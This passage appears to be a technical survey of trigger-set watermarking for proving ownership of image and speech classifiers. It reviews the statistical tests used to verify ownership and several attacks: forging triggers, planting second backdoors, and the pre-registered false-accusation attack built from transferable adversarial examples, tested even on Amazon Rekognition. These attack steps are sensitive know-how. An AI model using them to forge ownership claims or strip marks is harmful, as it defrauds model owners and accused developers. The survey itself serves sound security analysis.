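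An attacker can carry out the ambiguity attack without imitating the owner's triggers, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent it, though secrecy may well prevent imitation. Fan and colleagues' forged triggers were also nearly indistinguishable from the pictures they were made from, so a judge who expects ordinary-looking triggers has no reason to reject them.

Lee and colleagues trained their own encoders, each to produce pictures that resembled a given scheme's triggers and received a chosen label from the stolen network. This took 3 to 12 minutes per class. They used the pictures to help erase the owner's mark, but a thief could presumably present such pictures as triggers. Their combined attack also worked against the scheme of Li, Hu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's rate was 100% and the owner's rate was 12.6%.

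Li, Wenger and colleagues designed a piracy-resistant scheme that prevents a forger from freely choosing the trigger. The owner uses a private key to sign a short text consisting of an identifier and a time. Hashes of the signature determine the target label, the trigger's 6-by-6 pattern of black and white pixels, and the trigger's position in the image. The judge checks the signature with the owner's public key, recomputes the pattern and tests the model. A thief can't adjust the pixels step by step to suit the stolen network, because the judge rejects any pattern that doesn't come from a valid signature.

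The scheme also makes it hard to plant a second mark. The pattern replaces pixel values, which normally lie between 0 and 1, with 2,000 or −2,000. During the initial training, the owner teaches the network to ignore the pattern and classify the rest of the picture correctly, which Li, Wenger and colleagues call a null embedding. The owner also teaches it to give the target label when the pattern's two values are swapped. An ownership claim succeeds only if the network responds correctly to each version of the pattern at least 80% of the time.

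They then tried to plant other patterns with 5,000 training images (2,000 samples for two non-image tasks). The attempts lowered ordinary accuracy from 87–99% to 11–36%, and the new marks still failed the test. For handwritten digits, an attacker with all the training data needed about ten times as much computation as training a new network. The owner's mark lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 87.6% to 85.6%.

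This protects against forgery better than secrecy does, but it leaves two gaps. First, a thief can sign many different texts and test the resulting patterns on the stolen network until one works. Li, Wenger and colleagues tried 1,000 random marks on unmarked networks, and none passed. That makes a success rate above about 3 in 1,000 unlikely, but a thief can produce millions of signatures. Second, the extreme pixel values are hard to use in practice. An ordinary image file cannot hold a value 2,000 times the normal maximum, and a suspect who runs a remote service can clip all inputs to the usual range.

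### Registering models on a hosting platform

In 2021, *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment*, by Lounici, Njeh and colleagues, considered a platform that rents out many companies' models. Each company registers its model together with an encrypted trigger set. The platform can run any model on the triggers and see the answers, but it never sees the images. A company may claim only models that others registered after it registered its own. This rule stops a thief who forges triggers for a model already on the platform, but not one who registers a stolen model before its owner does.

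The rule also lets people benefit from registering early with a trigger set that future models will pass. Lounici and colleagues describe a simple way to do this by filling the set with ordinary images and their correct labels, so that every good model passes. Adi and colleagues' judge would notice, but a platform that cannot see the images would not. The proposed defence measures how often the new model agrees with an unmarked baseline model, both on the supposed triggers and on random inputs. The platform divides the first rate by the second and rejects the registration if the ratio is above a set limit. For example, 40% agreement on the supposed triggers and 20% on random inputs gives a ratio of 2.

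The check worked fairly well for handwritten digits, where different models agreed on random inputs at similar rates. On CIFAR-10 the rates varied widely, and the ratio could stay below 1 even when half of the triggers were ordinary images with correct labels. Lounici and colleagues suggested requiring more than 78% of the labels to match before a claim succeeds, because their CIFAR-10 models were about 78% accurate and could not exceed that level on correctly labelled images. This protection disappears as models improve, since a network that is 95% accurate would pass the threshold on such images.

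They also considered an accuser who labels random inputs with an existing model's outputs and hopes a later model will give the same ones. They put the chance of a favourable combination of models at about 2.5% per registration and called it negligible, although an accuser who could register 40 times would expect to find one. Two years later, Liu and colleagues tried adversarial examples made to fool models that don't exist yet, which neither of the earlier attacks had used.

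## What the reported numbers measure: success rates, test statistics and p-values

The trigger-set schemes of 2018 to 2021 count matching labels and compare the count with a threshold. Counting works less well for a published dataset, because a model that someone else trains on it may learn the pattern only partly, and an ordinary classifier also labels some pictures without the cross as trucks. In 2020, Li and colleagues therefore compared each picture with its marked copy and applied a statistical hypothesis test to the differences. Researchers still use this test with few changes. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) applies it to chest X-rays.

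### Success rate and ΔP

The trigger success rate is the share of marked test pictures that receive the target label. It should leave out pictures that already belong to the target class. One in ten CIFAR-10 test pictures is a truck, so if trucks were counted, a good classifier trained without the cross would still score about 10%.

In the 2020 experiments, with 5% of the training images marked, the success rate ranged from 74.0% for a white square on road signs to 99.5% for a black line on CIFAR-10 pictures. It is hard to say how high a rate in this range must be to count as evidence. The rate also doesn't measure how strongly the model reacts. If the cross raises the probability of "truck" from 1% to 45% but "ship" stays at 50%, the picture counts as a failure.

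ΔP is the average rise in the target label's probability when the trigger is added to an input. It is close to 1 for a strong backdoor and close to 0 for a model that the trigger doesn't affect.

Li and colleagues defined ΔP this way in 2022, but later papers define it differently. Kulkarni and colleagues reverse the subtraction in their printed formula, which would make ΔP negative for a guilty model, yet they report positive values. *CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of speech data, subtracts 1.2 times the score of an unmarked recording, so innocent models get clearly negative values.

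| Data | ΔP as defined | Innocent model | Model trained on the marked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (2022) | With trigger minus without | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays (2026) | Without trigger minus with | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Speech (2025) | Trigger score minus 1.2 × stranger's score | −0.38 | 0.29 |

The 0.29 in the last row is a strong result, but almost the same number in the middle row would be close to the value for a model that was not stolen.

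### The paired t-test and its margin

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester tries to refute. In the 2022 version, the null hypothesis is that the trigger raises the target label's probability by exactly a margin τ on average. The alternative is that it raises the probability by more. The tester:

1. draws m pictures, usually 100, that do not belong to the target class;
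2. sends each to the suspect model with and without the trigger;
3. computes t = (ΔP − τ) / (s / √m), where s is the standard deviation of the m differences;
4. looks up the p-value, which is the chance of a t at least this large if the null hypothesis were true;
5. rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

The test is called "paired" because it compares two probabilities for the same picture. A picture of a van that looks like a truck may get a high probability for "truck" both times, and subtracting one probability from the other removes the effect of that resemblance.

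Suppose the mean rise over 100 pictures is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the margin is 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√100 = 0.02, so t = (0.90 − 0.20)/0.02 = 35. The p-value is about 10⁻⁵⁷.

Now suppose the mean rise is only 0.05, with the same standard deviation and no margin. Then t = 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and the p-value is about 0.007. This is also well below the 0.05 level, although the trigger barely affects the model. A reader who saw only "p < 0.01" could not tell a trivial effect from a strong one, so a paper has to report ΔP as well. With a margin of 0.20, the same data give t = −7.5 and a p-value of practically 1.

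Li and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 in 2020. They repeated the test 100 times on each marked model and detected the backdoor every time, even where the success rate was only 74%. They reported this detection rate only for models trained on marked data, so it doesn't measure how often the test makes false accusations. The 2022 study lowered the margin to 0.2 and added two now-customary controls, neither of which should lead to an accusation. In the independent-model control, the tester tries the owner's trigger on a model trained on clean data, and in the independent-trigger control, a different trigger on the marked model.

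In both controls on photographs, ΔP was within about 0.001 of zero and the p-value was 1. A p-value of 1 here means only that ΔP was well below the margin. In two controls on graph data (networks of researchers and of online discussions), ΔP was around 0.1 and the p-value was still 1.

The test's result can depend heavily on the margin, as it did in the chest X-ray study. The trigger there is a faint alteration that a separate network computes for each X-ray, and the target label is "No Finding". Kulkarni and colleagues tested 100 images with a margin of 0.25. On an innocent model, which was never trained on the marked data, ΔP was 0.2564 and the p-value was 0.41, so the test did not flag it. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.28. Without the margin, t would have been about 9 and the p-value roughly 10⁻¹⁴, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the model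 had been trained on the marked data.

SSCL-BW, an earlier method tested for comparison, came closer to a false accusation. Its ΔP on an innocent model was 0.2925, with a p-value of 0.058. With the same mean and standard deviation over 200 images instead of 100, the p-value would have been about 0.013. More data makes the test better at detecting that 0.2925 is larger than 0.25, but that real difference is not evidence of copying.

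Kulkarni and colleagues describe their improvement as a 12% lower probability of false positives. The 12% matches the relative drop in ΔP from 0.2925 to 0.2564, but ΔP is not a false-positive rate. Measuring a false-positive rate would require testing many innocent models.

### How to read the exponents

Papers in this field often report p-values such as 10⁻⁸⁷ or 10⁻¹³². Both of these come from the 2022 study and are for the same type of network on CIFAR-10, with a line and a cross as triggers. The values of ΔP were 0.98 and 0.99. The p-values differ by 45 orders of magnitude because the 100 differences varied more in one test than in the other, with implied standard deviations of about 0.11 and 0.04. If 99 pictures rise by 1 and one doesn't change, the standard deviation is already 0.10, so a single picture could account for most of the gap between the p-values.

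P-values this small also depend on the t-test's assumption that averages follow a bell curve even extremely far from the centre. But probabilities can't exceed 1, and a marked model's responses cluster near that limit. A test that used only the direction of each of the 100 differences could never give a p-value below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Treating 10⁻¹³² as stronger evidence than 10⁻⁸⁷ would be unwise.

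Li and colleagues also worked out in 2022 how high the success rate W must be for the t-test to succeed. If the target label's probability on unmarked pictures is below β, the owner can reject the null hypothesis when

√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t* · √(W − W²),

where t* is the value that t must exceed at the chosen level, about 1.66 for 100 pictures and the 0.05 level. The proof treats every marked picture as a hit or a miss, so it is an approximation for a test that uses probabilities. With β = 0.05 and τ = 0.2, a success rate of about 33% is enough for 100 pictures. For 1,000 pictures it is about 27%, and with unlimited pictures the requirement falls to β + τ, or 25%, but no lower. Without a margin, it would keep falling towards 5%.

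Some researchers now deliberately rely on weak triggers. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled pictures by making two altered versions of the same picture produce similar outputs. The owner of an unlabelled dataset can't attach a target label, so backdoors are harder to plant. With a coloured patch on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the success rate ranged from about 13% to 39%, depending on the training method, compared with 10% for random guessing. Dai and colleagues argue that even such a weak effect can serve as evidence if it measurably shifts the model's responses. Instead of counting labels, they measure how tightly marked pictures cluster in the network's output.

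A test can detect a weak effect. With about 270 pictures, a rate of 13% differs significantly from 10%. It is harder to know that an innocent model's rate would be 10%. A clean classifier might label pictures with a coloured patch "truck" 13% of the time even if it was never trained to do so, so a weak trigger needs to be tested on many innocent models for comparison.

### When the model returns only labels

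A remote service may return only a label, such as "truck", without probabilities. The t-test needs probabilities, so Li and colleagues switched in 2022 to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. In its general form, this test takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences from smallest (rank 1) to largest while ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If positive and negative differences are equally likely, this sum should be about half the total of all the ranks. With five pairs, for example, the ranks add up to 15. All five differences would be positive by chance once in 32 tries, so a sum of 15 gives a p-value of 0.031.

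Their null hypothesis is that the model gives a marked image some label other than the target label. *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li and colleagues' 2024 study of accused companies, words the null hypothesis more clearly, as the model not favouring the target label for marked images. The significance level is again 0.05.

A test based on ranks needs numbers, but class labels have no natural size. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 (airplane) to 9 (truck), and the order has no meaning. The 2022 study recommends a target label near the middle of the numbering, because the test may otherwise miss a stolen dataset when the success rate is not high enough. For CIFAR-10 it used class 5, "dog", and drew the test pictures only from the first two classes to make the results more stable. Renumbering the classes could therefore change the p-value without any change in the model's answers.

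The results were less decisive than with probabilities. For a line stamped on ImageNet pictures, which had a success rate of 95.9% on one network, the t-test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁴ and the Wilcoxon test gave 0.014. At a significance level of 0.01 instead of 0.05, three of the 16 marked photograph models would have gone undetected.

The Wilcoxon test on class numbers is a poor choice for ownership verification. In the 2024 study, it failed to detect an ImageNet network trained on data marked with a faint line. The trigger had a success rate of 81.0% and the t-test gave a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the Wilcoxon p-value was 1. The labels contained plenty of evidence, which a simple sign test could have used by counting the switches in each direction. If 81 of 100 pictures switch to the target label when the owner adds the trigger and none switch away from it, the sign test gives a p-value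 of 2⁻⁸¹, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

### A success-rate condition for speaker verification

The speech study replaces the class numbers with accept-or-reject decisions. A speaker-verification system stores the voiceprints of enrolled people and accepts a recording if it is similar enough to one of them. The system's operator enrols people after the dataset is public, so the dataset owner can't choose a target label in advance. Li and colleagues sorted the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and planted a different quiet tone in each group. Any voice enrolled later should then resemble at least one of the 20 tones.

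Playing 20 tones gives an innocent system 20 chances to accept one by mistake. A system that wrongly accepts 5% of strangers would accept at least one stranger in a group of 20 64% of the time. Each trial therefore compares the 20 tones with recordings of 20 people who are not enrolled. The study ran 60 trials per test and chose new speakers for each trial.

If the system reveals its similarity scores, the tester takes the highest score among the tones and the highest among the strangers. The null hypothesis is that the tones' score is on average 1.2 times the strangers' score, so the margin here is a factor rather than a fixed amount. The tester applies a paired t-test as before.

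Li and colleagues proved a success-rate condition for a simplified version of this test. A trial counts as a win if the best tone scores more than 1.2 times as much as the best stranger. The simplified null hypothesis is that the tones win half the time, as in a series of coin tosses. With m trials, the owner can reject it if the share of wins W satisfies

W > 1/2 + t* / (2√(m − 1 + t*²)).

For 60 trials at the 0.05 level, t* is about 1.67 and the fraction is 1.67/15.7, or 0.106. The tones must win more than 60.6% of the trials, or at least 37 of the 60. With 20 trials the requirement is about 68%, and with 100 it is about 58%.

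The study compares this limit with the success rates in its tables, the lowest of which is 55.3%. It correctly explains that the full t-test can still succeed there because the test also uses the size of each difference, but the two percentages measure different things. The success rates measure how often the system accepts a tone, while the limit applies to how often a tone scores higher than a stranger. A tone can score higher than every stranger and still fall below the system's acceptance threshold.

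If the system returns only "accept" or "reject", the null hypothesis is that it accepts at least one tone as often as it accepts at least one stranger. Trials in which it accepts both or neither don't help to decide this. The Wilcoxon test then reduces to counting the trials in which only the tones succeeded against those in which only the strangers did. Li and colleagues give the result as

z = √m · (W − F) / √(W + F − 2ρ),

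where W is now the share of trials with an accepted tone, F the share with an accepted stranger, and ρ the share with both. At the 0.05 level, z must exceed 1.645.

If the system never accepts a stranger, the formula simplifies to the square root of the number of successful trials, so three successes would pass (√3 = 1.73). But three successes and no failures have a probability of 1 in 8 under the null hypothesis, far above 0.05. The bell-curve approximation is unreliable for such small numbers, so the study adds an exact test. This test requires five successes, because 1/2⁵ = 0.031 is below 0.05 and 1/2⁴ = 0.0625 is not.

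This condition is easy to meet. When the researchers randomly changed the volume of the recordings, the success rate on one network fell to 20.6%, or about 12 of 60 trials, which still meets the condition if the network accepts no strangers. The comparison with strangers matters more than the success rate. On the speech collection TIMIT with one enrolled speaker, an older type of network accepted a tone in 80.7% of trials, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴. A newer one accepted a tone in 55.3% of trials but had a smaller p-value, probably because the older network also accepts strangers more often.

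The smallest p-values in the study call for some caution. With 60 trials, the formula can't produce a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, even if the tones succeed every time and the strangers never do. The table lists several values as 0, meaning too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, so they do not follow from the formula for a single run. The proofs also assume that all trials are independent, but the study set aside 50 speakers for testing and every trial needs at least 21, so the same people must appear in many trials.

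### Random labels and rarity

A trigger set with a randomly drawn label for each image allows a different calculation. Suppose there are c classes and s triggers. Whatever label the model gives to an image, a random label agrees with it with probability 1/c. The number of matches M then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of at least m matches is

P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(s, k) · (1/c)^k · (1 − 1/c)^(s−k), summed from k = m to s.

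Here C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the s triggers match. Kallas and Furon express this probability as rarity, R = −log₂ P(M ≥ m), measured in bits. Each additional bit halves the probability, so 10 bits correspond to about 1 in 1,000 and 20 bits to about 1 in a million.

In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, with ten classes, the model gave the expected label to 33 of 40 triggers. If each trigger independently had a 0.1 chance of matching, the probability of exactly 33 matches would be C(40, 33) × 0.1³³ × 0.9⁷, or about 8.9 × 10⁻²⁷. Including 34 to 40 matches adds only about 2%, for a total of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷, or about 86 bits of rarity.

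The Hoeffding bound, the simpler formula applied earlier to the 2018 scheme, gives e^(−2 × 40 × (0.825 − 0.1)²), or 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is about 61 bits. The bound is about 60 million times larger than the exact probability because it has to hold for a wide range of distributions and does not use the fact that a match is unlikely. It is conservative because it understates how rare the result is, but an owner who relies on it will plant more triggers than necessary.

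The tables in *ROSE* also list 86 bits for this case, but the text gives 97. The tables list 97 bits for a rate of 87.5%, or 35 matches out of 40. The exact formula confirms both table entries, so the 97 in the text is probably a mistake.

Unlike a success rate, rarity takes account of the number of triggers. After strong JPEG compression of the inputs, a CIFAR-10 network recognised 57.8% of its 128 triggers. The rarity of that result was 131 bits, even though the rate is much lower than the 82.5% for 40 triggers. A judge who required 20 bits could accept a rate of about 40% with 40 triggers and about 25% with 128.

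### What a small p-value leaves open

A p-value of 0.007 means that such a result would have a 0.7% chance of occurring if the null hypothesis held. People easily mistake this for the chance that the accused is innocent, which can be very different. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, of which ten used the dataset. If the null hypothesis were exactly true for the other 990, testing at the 0.05 level would produce about 50 false accusations, five times the number of guilty models. A margin reduces false accusations for a hand-picked pattern, because most innocent models stay far below the margin.

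Even a correct rejection of the null hypotheses above shows only how the model responds, not who made the trigger or when. The hypotheses concern a rise in probability, a preference for a label or a rate of acceptance. Kallas and Furon point out that a positive result doesn't show that the key existed before the model did. Li and colleagues formalized this in 2024 by proving that if a model responds in the same way to two different triggers, any statistic computed from its responses has the same distribution for both. Their forged triggers obtained p-values comparable to those of the owner's trigger.

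Asking the model more questions doesn't help with this. In 2022, Li and colleagues repeated the t-test on the same marked models with different numbers of pictures:

| Trigger and data | 20 pictures | 60 pictures | 100 pictures | 140 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped cross, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 10⁻¹³² | 10⁻¹⁴⁹ |
| Faint cross, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰³ | 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| Faint cross, ImageNet | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁹ | 10⁻⁴¹ | 10⁻⁶⁷ |

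The models and triggers are the same across each row. The test samples pictures at random, not triggers, so a larger sample makes it more certain that this pattern works on this model, but not how many other patterns would work too. The speech study's proofs explicitly assume this arrangement, with new speakers in every trial and a fixed set of tones.

The probability of matching every label by chance depends heavily on how the owner chose the labels. Suppose a model with ten classes answers "truck" for all 40 pictures stamped with a cross. If the owner had drawn a separate random label for each picture, 40 matches would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, or 133 bits. But the owner chose a single target label for all of them, so someone who guessed one label for the whole list would be right one time in ten, or 3.3 bits, whether the list had 40 pictures or 4,000. A longer list also doesn't make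 forgery much harder, because a forger who has found one pattern that works on nearly every picture can stamp it on as many as the judge wants. With separate random labels, the forger's work grows with the list, because each additional picture has to produce its own label.

The choice of pattern is also evidence, since most patterns don't make the model label every picture a truck. To measure how unusual the cross is, a judge could test 999 random patterns on the suspect model and count how many work as well. If none did, the p-value would be 1 in 1,000. That is much weaker than 10⁻¹³², but it concerns the trigger rather than the pictures. The independent-trigger control is a small version of this experiment, usually with one alternative pattern.

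Even this p-value is valid only if the claimant's pattern was as random as the other 999. Rarity depends on the same assumption about the labels. Someone who tries random keys against a model needs about 1/p attempts to find one that passes. For 86 bits, that is roughly 10²⁶ attempts, or more than two billion years at a billion attempts per second. But a thief with the model's parameters can fit pictures to random labels, as Fan and colleagues did. With 40 such pictures and 40 matches, the formula still gives 133 bits, although the thief was almost certain to succeed.

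Owners can also weaken the assumption unintentionally. The network that makes the triggers for the chest X-rays is trained to fool a clean classifier into answering "No Finding". Adversarial examples are made the same way, which may be why an innocent model showed a ΔP of 0.26. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the alterations resemble features that classifiers learn from ordinary X-rays, and suggest using patterns less like those features.

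## False claims registered before the accused model exists

A trustworthy registration date settles most disputes over forged triggers, because a thief can fit triggers to a stolen network only after obtaining it. But a false accuser can prepare and register triggers before the accused network has been trained, and so have the earlier date.

### What a date settles

In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) described a detailed rule for dating models and trigger sets, for use by a company that rents out access to a classifier and fears that a customer will train a copy on its answers. The company publishes a hash of its model on a time-stamped bulletin board and later adds a hash of each trigger set. A customer who wants to contest an accusation must show an earlier published hash of their own model. The judge checks that this model gives the same answers as the one under test, so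 the customer can't present a different old model.

Most published schemes don't explicitly require a date. Liu and colleagues added this requirement to all the schemes they studied, to test their attack under the hardest conditions. In their version, the commitment covers the claimant's name, the claimant's model, the trigger images and the labels. The dated commitment defeats three kinds of forgery: recovering the owner's triggers and claiming them, planting a second backdoor, and searching for inputs that the network already mislabels.

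*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) applies the same remedy to spiking neural networks, whose units add up incoming signals and fire when the total reaches a threshold. The owner secretly chooses 64 units and trains the network so that a secret input leaves each one above or below its threshold, which gives one bit of a 64-bit key. Anyone who has the finished model file can pick units that already produce some other key, and that key also passes the test. The owner therefore sends a hash of the key, the owner's identity and the exact model file to a timestamp service before releasing the model.

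A registration date doesn't show how many other claims the same person has registered. *MeMark* accepts a key if at least 51 of the 64 bits match, which happens about once in a million tries with random keys. Riaño and colleagues tested 30,000 random keys and, as expected, none passed. Somebody who registered a million keys would expect about one to match a given model. Szyller and colleagues had allowed for this by having the judge count a company's registered trigger sets and multiply the chance of an accidental match by that number. With a million customers, ten classes and up to half of the labels allowed to be wrong, 109 triggers per customer keep the overall chance below 2⁻⁶⁴. The calculation assumes that labels match only by chance, but a false accuser can get many more matches than chance would produce.

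### Preparing a claim in advance

Liu and colleagues posted their attack in 2023 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. Their accuser knows nothing about the victim's future model but has similar data, for example other photographs of the same ten classes. The attack goes as follows:

1. The accuser trains a classifier on this data, and several more classifiers as stand-ins for models that other people might build.
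2. The accuser takes 100 photographs and alters each one slightly until the classifiers mislabel it.
3. The accuser lists the altered photographs with their wrong labels, commits to the list and to the first classifier, and obtains a date.
4. When somebody else releases a classifier for the same task, the accuser claims that it is a copy.

The second step uses adversarial examples, and the extra classifiers make them more likely to transfer. For a photograph with true label y, the accuser looks for an altered version x̂ that makes this sum as large as possible:

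ℒ(x̂, y) = L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ β_F · L(F(x̂), y).

Here F_A is the accuser's own classifier, the sum runs over the other classifiers F, and L is the cross-entropy, which is large when a classifier gives the true label a low probability. Each weight β_F is 1 divided by the number of other classifiers, so the other classifiers together have the same total weight as F_A.

Suppose the photograph shows a ship and there are ten other classifiers. The accuser's own model and seven of the ten give "ship" a probability of only 0.05, but the remaining three still give it 0.90. The cross-entropy is 3.0 for each fooled model and about 0.1 for each of the others. Adding the 3.0 for the accuser's model to the average of 2.1 for the other ten gives a total of 5.1. Fooling the last three would raise the total to 6.0, so the search continues for changes that fool them too. An alteration that fools eleven separately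 trained classifiers probably exploits something that classifiers generally learn from such photographs, and will probably fool a twelfth.

The search repeats one update 100 times:

x̂ ← Clip(x̂ + α · sign(∇ℒ(x̂, y))).

This is the fast gradient sign method, repeated in small steps of α = 0.03. Clipping then keeps each value within 16 of the original, evidently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People can still easily recognise what the picture shows.

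If the accuser can choose the labels, they record whichever wrong label the classifiers agree on. Some schemes prescribe a label. In that case, y is the prescribed wrong label, and the accuser subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more probable. These targeted examples usually transfer less well.

The finished claim passes all four of the judge's checks:

| What the judge checks | Why the false claim passes |
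|---|---|
| The accuser's own model gives the listed labels | The accuser altered the photographs until it did |
| The suspect model gives enough of the listed labels | The alterations transfer to models trained on similar data |
| The commitment matches the name, model, images and labels | The accuser really did commit to them |
| The commitment is older than any commitment to the suspect model | The accuser registered it before the victim trained the model |

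The labels are also wrong for their images, as Adi and colleagues required in 2018. An honest owner trains the network to give these labels, while the accuser's network gives them without such training, and none of the checks detects the difference.

### Three ways to set the threshold

The second check needs a threshold, the share of labels that the suspect model must match. Liu and colleagues assumed that the judge sets one threshold for all claims under a given scheme before receiving any of them. To do so, the judge plays the part of an honest owner, marks a model, and measures how other models respond to the honest trigger set. They compared three choices:

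- **Independent:** the judge trains several unrelated models and takes the highest score among them. This threshold is low, and even an innocent model may exceed it.
- **Extracted:** the judge makes several copies of the marked model and takes the lowest score among them. This threshold is usually high.
- **Mixed:** the judge averages over both groups. In the published figures this is the midpoint between the other two thresholds. Liu and colleagues considered it the most sensible choice in practice.

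The copies were made by training the marked model a little further on its own training images, labelled with the model's outputs. These copies are very similar to the original, so this method makes it especially hard for a false accuser to succeed.

### Results on photographs

In the hardest version of the experiment, the accuser and the victim used different halves of CIFAR-10 and different architectures. The accuser's network was 89.3% accurate and the victim's was 86.3% accurate. The accuser trained ten more classifiers, because two had not been enough. Each trigger set contained 100 images, and the reported scores are averages over five runs.

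The table covers five schemes. Adi and colleagues use abstract images as triggers, and Li, Hu and colleagues use encoder-made triggers that look ordinary. EWE gives one label to stamped pictures from a single class and trains the network to process them much like ordinary pictures, so that copies will inherit the mark. DAWN, from Szyller and colleagues, chooses labels with a secret key. With conferrable examples, the owner searches for adversarial examples that fool the owner's model and its copies but no independent model, and plants nothing in the model. A false accuser omits the requirement that the examples fool no independent model.

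| Scheme (CIFAR-10) | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Encoder-made triggers | 23.0% | 61.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

Every false claim exceeded the mixed threshold. Against the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the innocent model matched 94.3% of the labels, nearly twice the extracted threshold. If the labels had been random, the binomial formula would put the chance of 94 or more matches out of 100 at about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁶, so a judge who relied on that number would be practically certain that the innocent model was stolen.

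Liu and colleagues name one exception at the extracted threshold, the encoder-made triggers. The threshold there was 100%, so a false claim would have had to match every label. That threshold is useless in practice, because a thief could escape it by getting a single trigger wrong. Their figures contain a second exception that they don't mention. DAWN's extracted threshold on CIFAR-10 was 76%, and the false claim reached only 69.3%. But Szyller and colleagues, who created DAWN, had proposed accepting a claim when more than half of the labels match, and the false claim would have succeeded by that standard.

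The five successes are not separate results, since the scores repeat. The accuser scored 94.3% wherever any wrong label was allowed and 69.3% where the scheme prescribed one. Liu and colleagues attribute the high score to different models' tendency to confuse a CIFAR-10 picture with the same neighbouring class, so the accuser seems to have used altered photographs even against the scheme with abstract images. Abstract pictures have no such neighbouring class, so altered versions of them might transfer less well.

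On ten ImageNet classes, the order reversed, and false claims scored 87.6% with a prescribed label and 72.6% with a free choice of label. Different models made different mistakes on these larger images, so pushing them all towards the same mistake helped. Both scores exceeded every threshold except the 100% for encoder-made triggers.

Models similar to the accuser's are easier to accuse falsely. When the victim used the accuser's architecture but still had different CIFAR-10 images, the scores rose to 98% with a free choice of label and 100% with a prescribed one. *SWAP* (2025) reports a related result for CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. Adversarial examples made on CLIP also fooled classifiers that others had adapted from it by prompt tuning, which adjusts the text part of the input. Each pixel could change by at most 8 out of 255, half of what Liu and colleagues allowed.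 A forger can study what classifiers built on the same public model have in common, even if their developers worked independently.

The accuser doesn't need an especially good model either. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat every mixed threshold against a victim with 86.3%. On ImageNet, 71.3% was enough against a victim with 85.9%. The attack also takes little computation. Training ten extra CIFAR-10 classifiers took about three hours on one graphics processor, and making the trigger set took 14 minutes. The accuser can then use the same set against any number of later models.

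### Amazon's face classifier

Liu and colleagues also tried a commercial service, Amazon Rekognition, whose architecture and training data they did not know. They trained a classifier on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and altered 100 faces so that it would confuse "female" with "male". With only two extra classifiers, they got Rekognition to mislabel about 68% of the altered faces. In five examples, Rekognition's confidence was at least 99.8% for "female" before the alteration and between 88.3% and 99.9% for "male" afterwards.

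With only two labels, any error by an innocent model counts as a match. On CIFAR-10, the innocent model has to make the same error as the accuser's model, out of nine possible ones. Random guessing would match 50% of the labels in the two-label test, but a good face classifier does not guess at random, so the 68% match rate is still evidence that the alterations transferred to a system the accuser had never seen. For tasks with many classes, it is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result.

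The thresholds for this task were also easy to beat. They were 25.7%, 42.4% and 59.0% for the scheme of Adi and colleagues, and 3.7%, 2.9% and 2.0% for EWE. The EWE thresholds mean that copies of the marked model matched fewer labels than unrelated models did. A test with such thresholds can't identify a thief, so beating them proves little.

A sixth scheme, dataset inference, uses no wrong labels. Models tend to be more confident about the data they learned from, so the scheme scores the difference in a model's confidence between the claimant's training images and public ones. An accuser can alter the supposed training images to make them easy for all classifiers. On Rekognition, the score was 0 without the attack and 99.9% with it. On CIFAR-10, an independent model could score 90% even without the attack, more than the 72.8% of a real copy, so the attack was hardly necessary.

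### Why DAWN's keyed labels did not help

DAWN seems likely to resist this attack because the claimant can't choose labels freely. The service computes a keyed hash of each customer's input, a string of 256 bits that nobody can predict without the secret key. The first 128 bits determine whether the customer gets a wrong answer, which happens for fewer than 0.5% of inputs. The other 128 bits determine how the service shuffles the class probabilities, and therefore which wrong answer the customer gets. If a customer trains a copy of the model on these answers, the copy also learns the wrong ones.

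Forging a trigger would be very difficult if the service hashed the exact pixels. Suppose the hash assigns "frog" to a picture of a ship. The forger starts altering the picture so that classifiers will label it "frog", but changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash, which might assign "deer". The prescribed label would keep changing during the search.

If the hash used exact pixels, a thief could send each picture several times with tiny changes and discard any that got inconsistent answers. Szyller and colleagues therefore hash a coarse description of the picture, which small changes seldom affect. They take about 100 values from a middle layer of the network and record only whether each is above or below its median. On handwritten digits, small changes left this description the same for more than 85% of the wrongly answered inputs.

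A false accuser benefits from the same stability. The hash assigns "frog" to the original picture, the accuser alters the picture slightly until classifiers label it "frog", and the hash still assigns "frog". Liu and colleagues used the published code for the coarse description and found that more than 88% of their altered pictures kept their assigned label, and the accuser can discard the rest.

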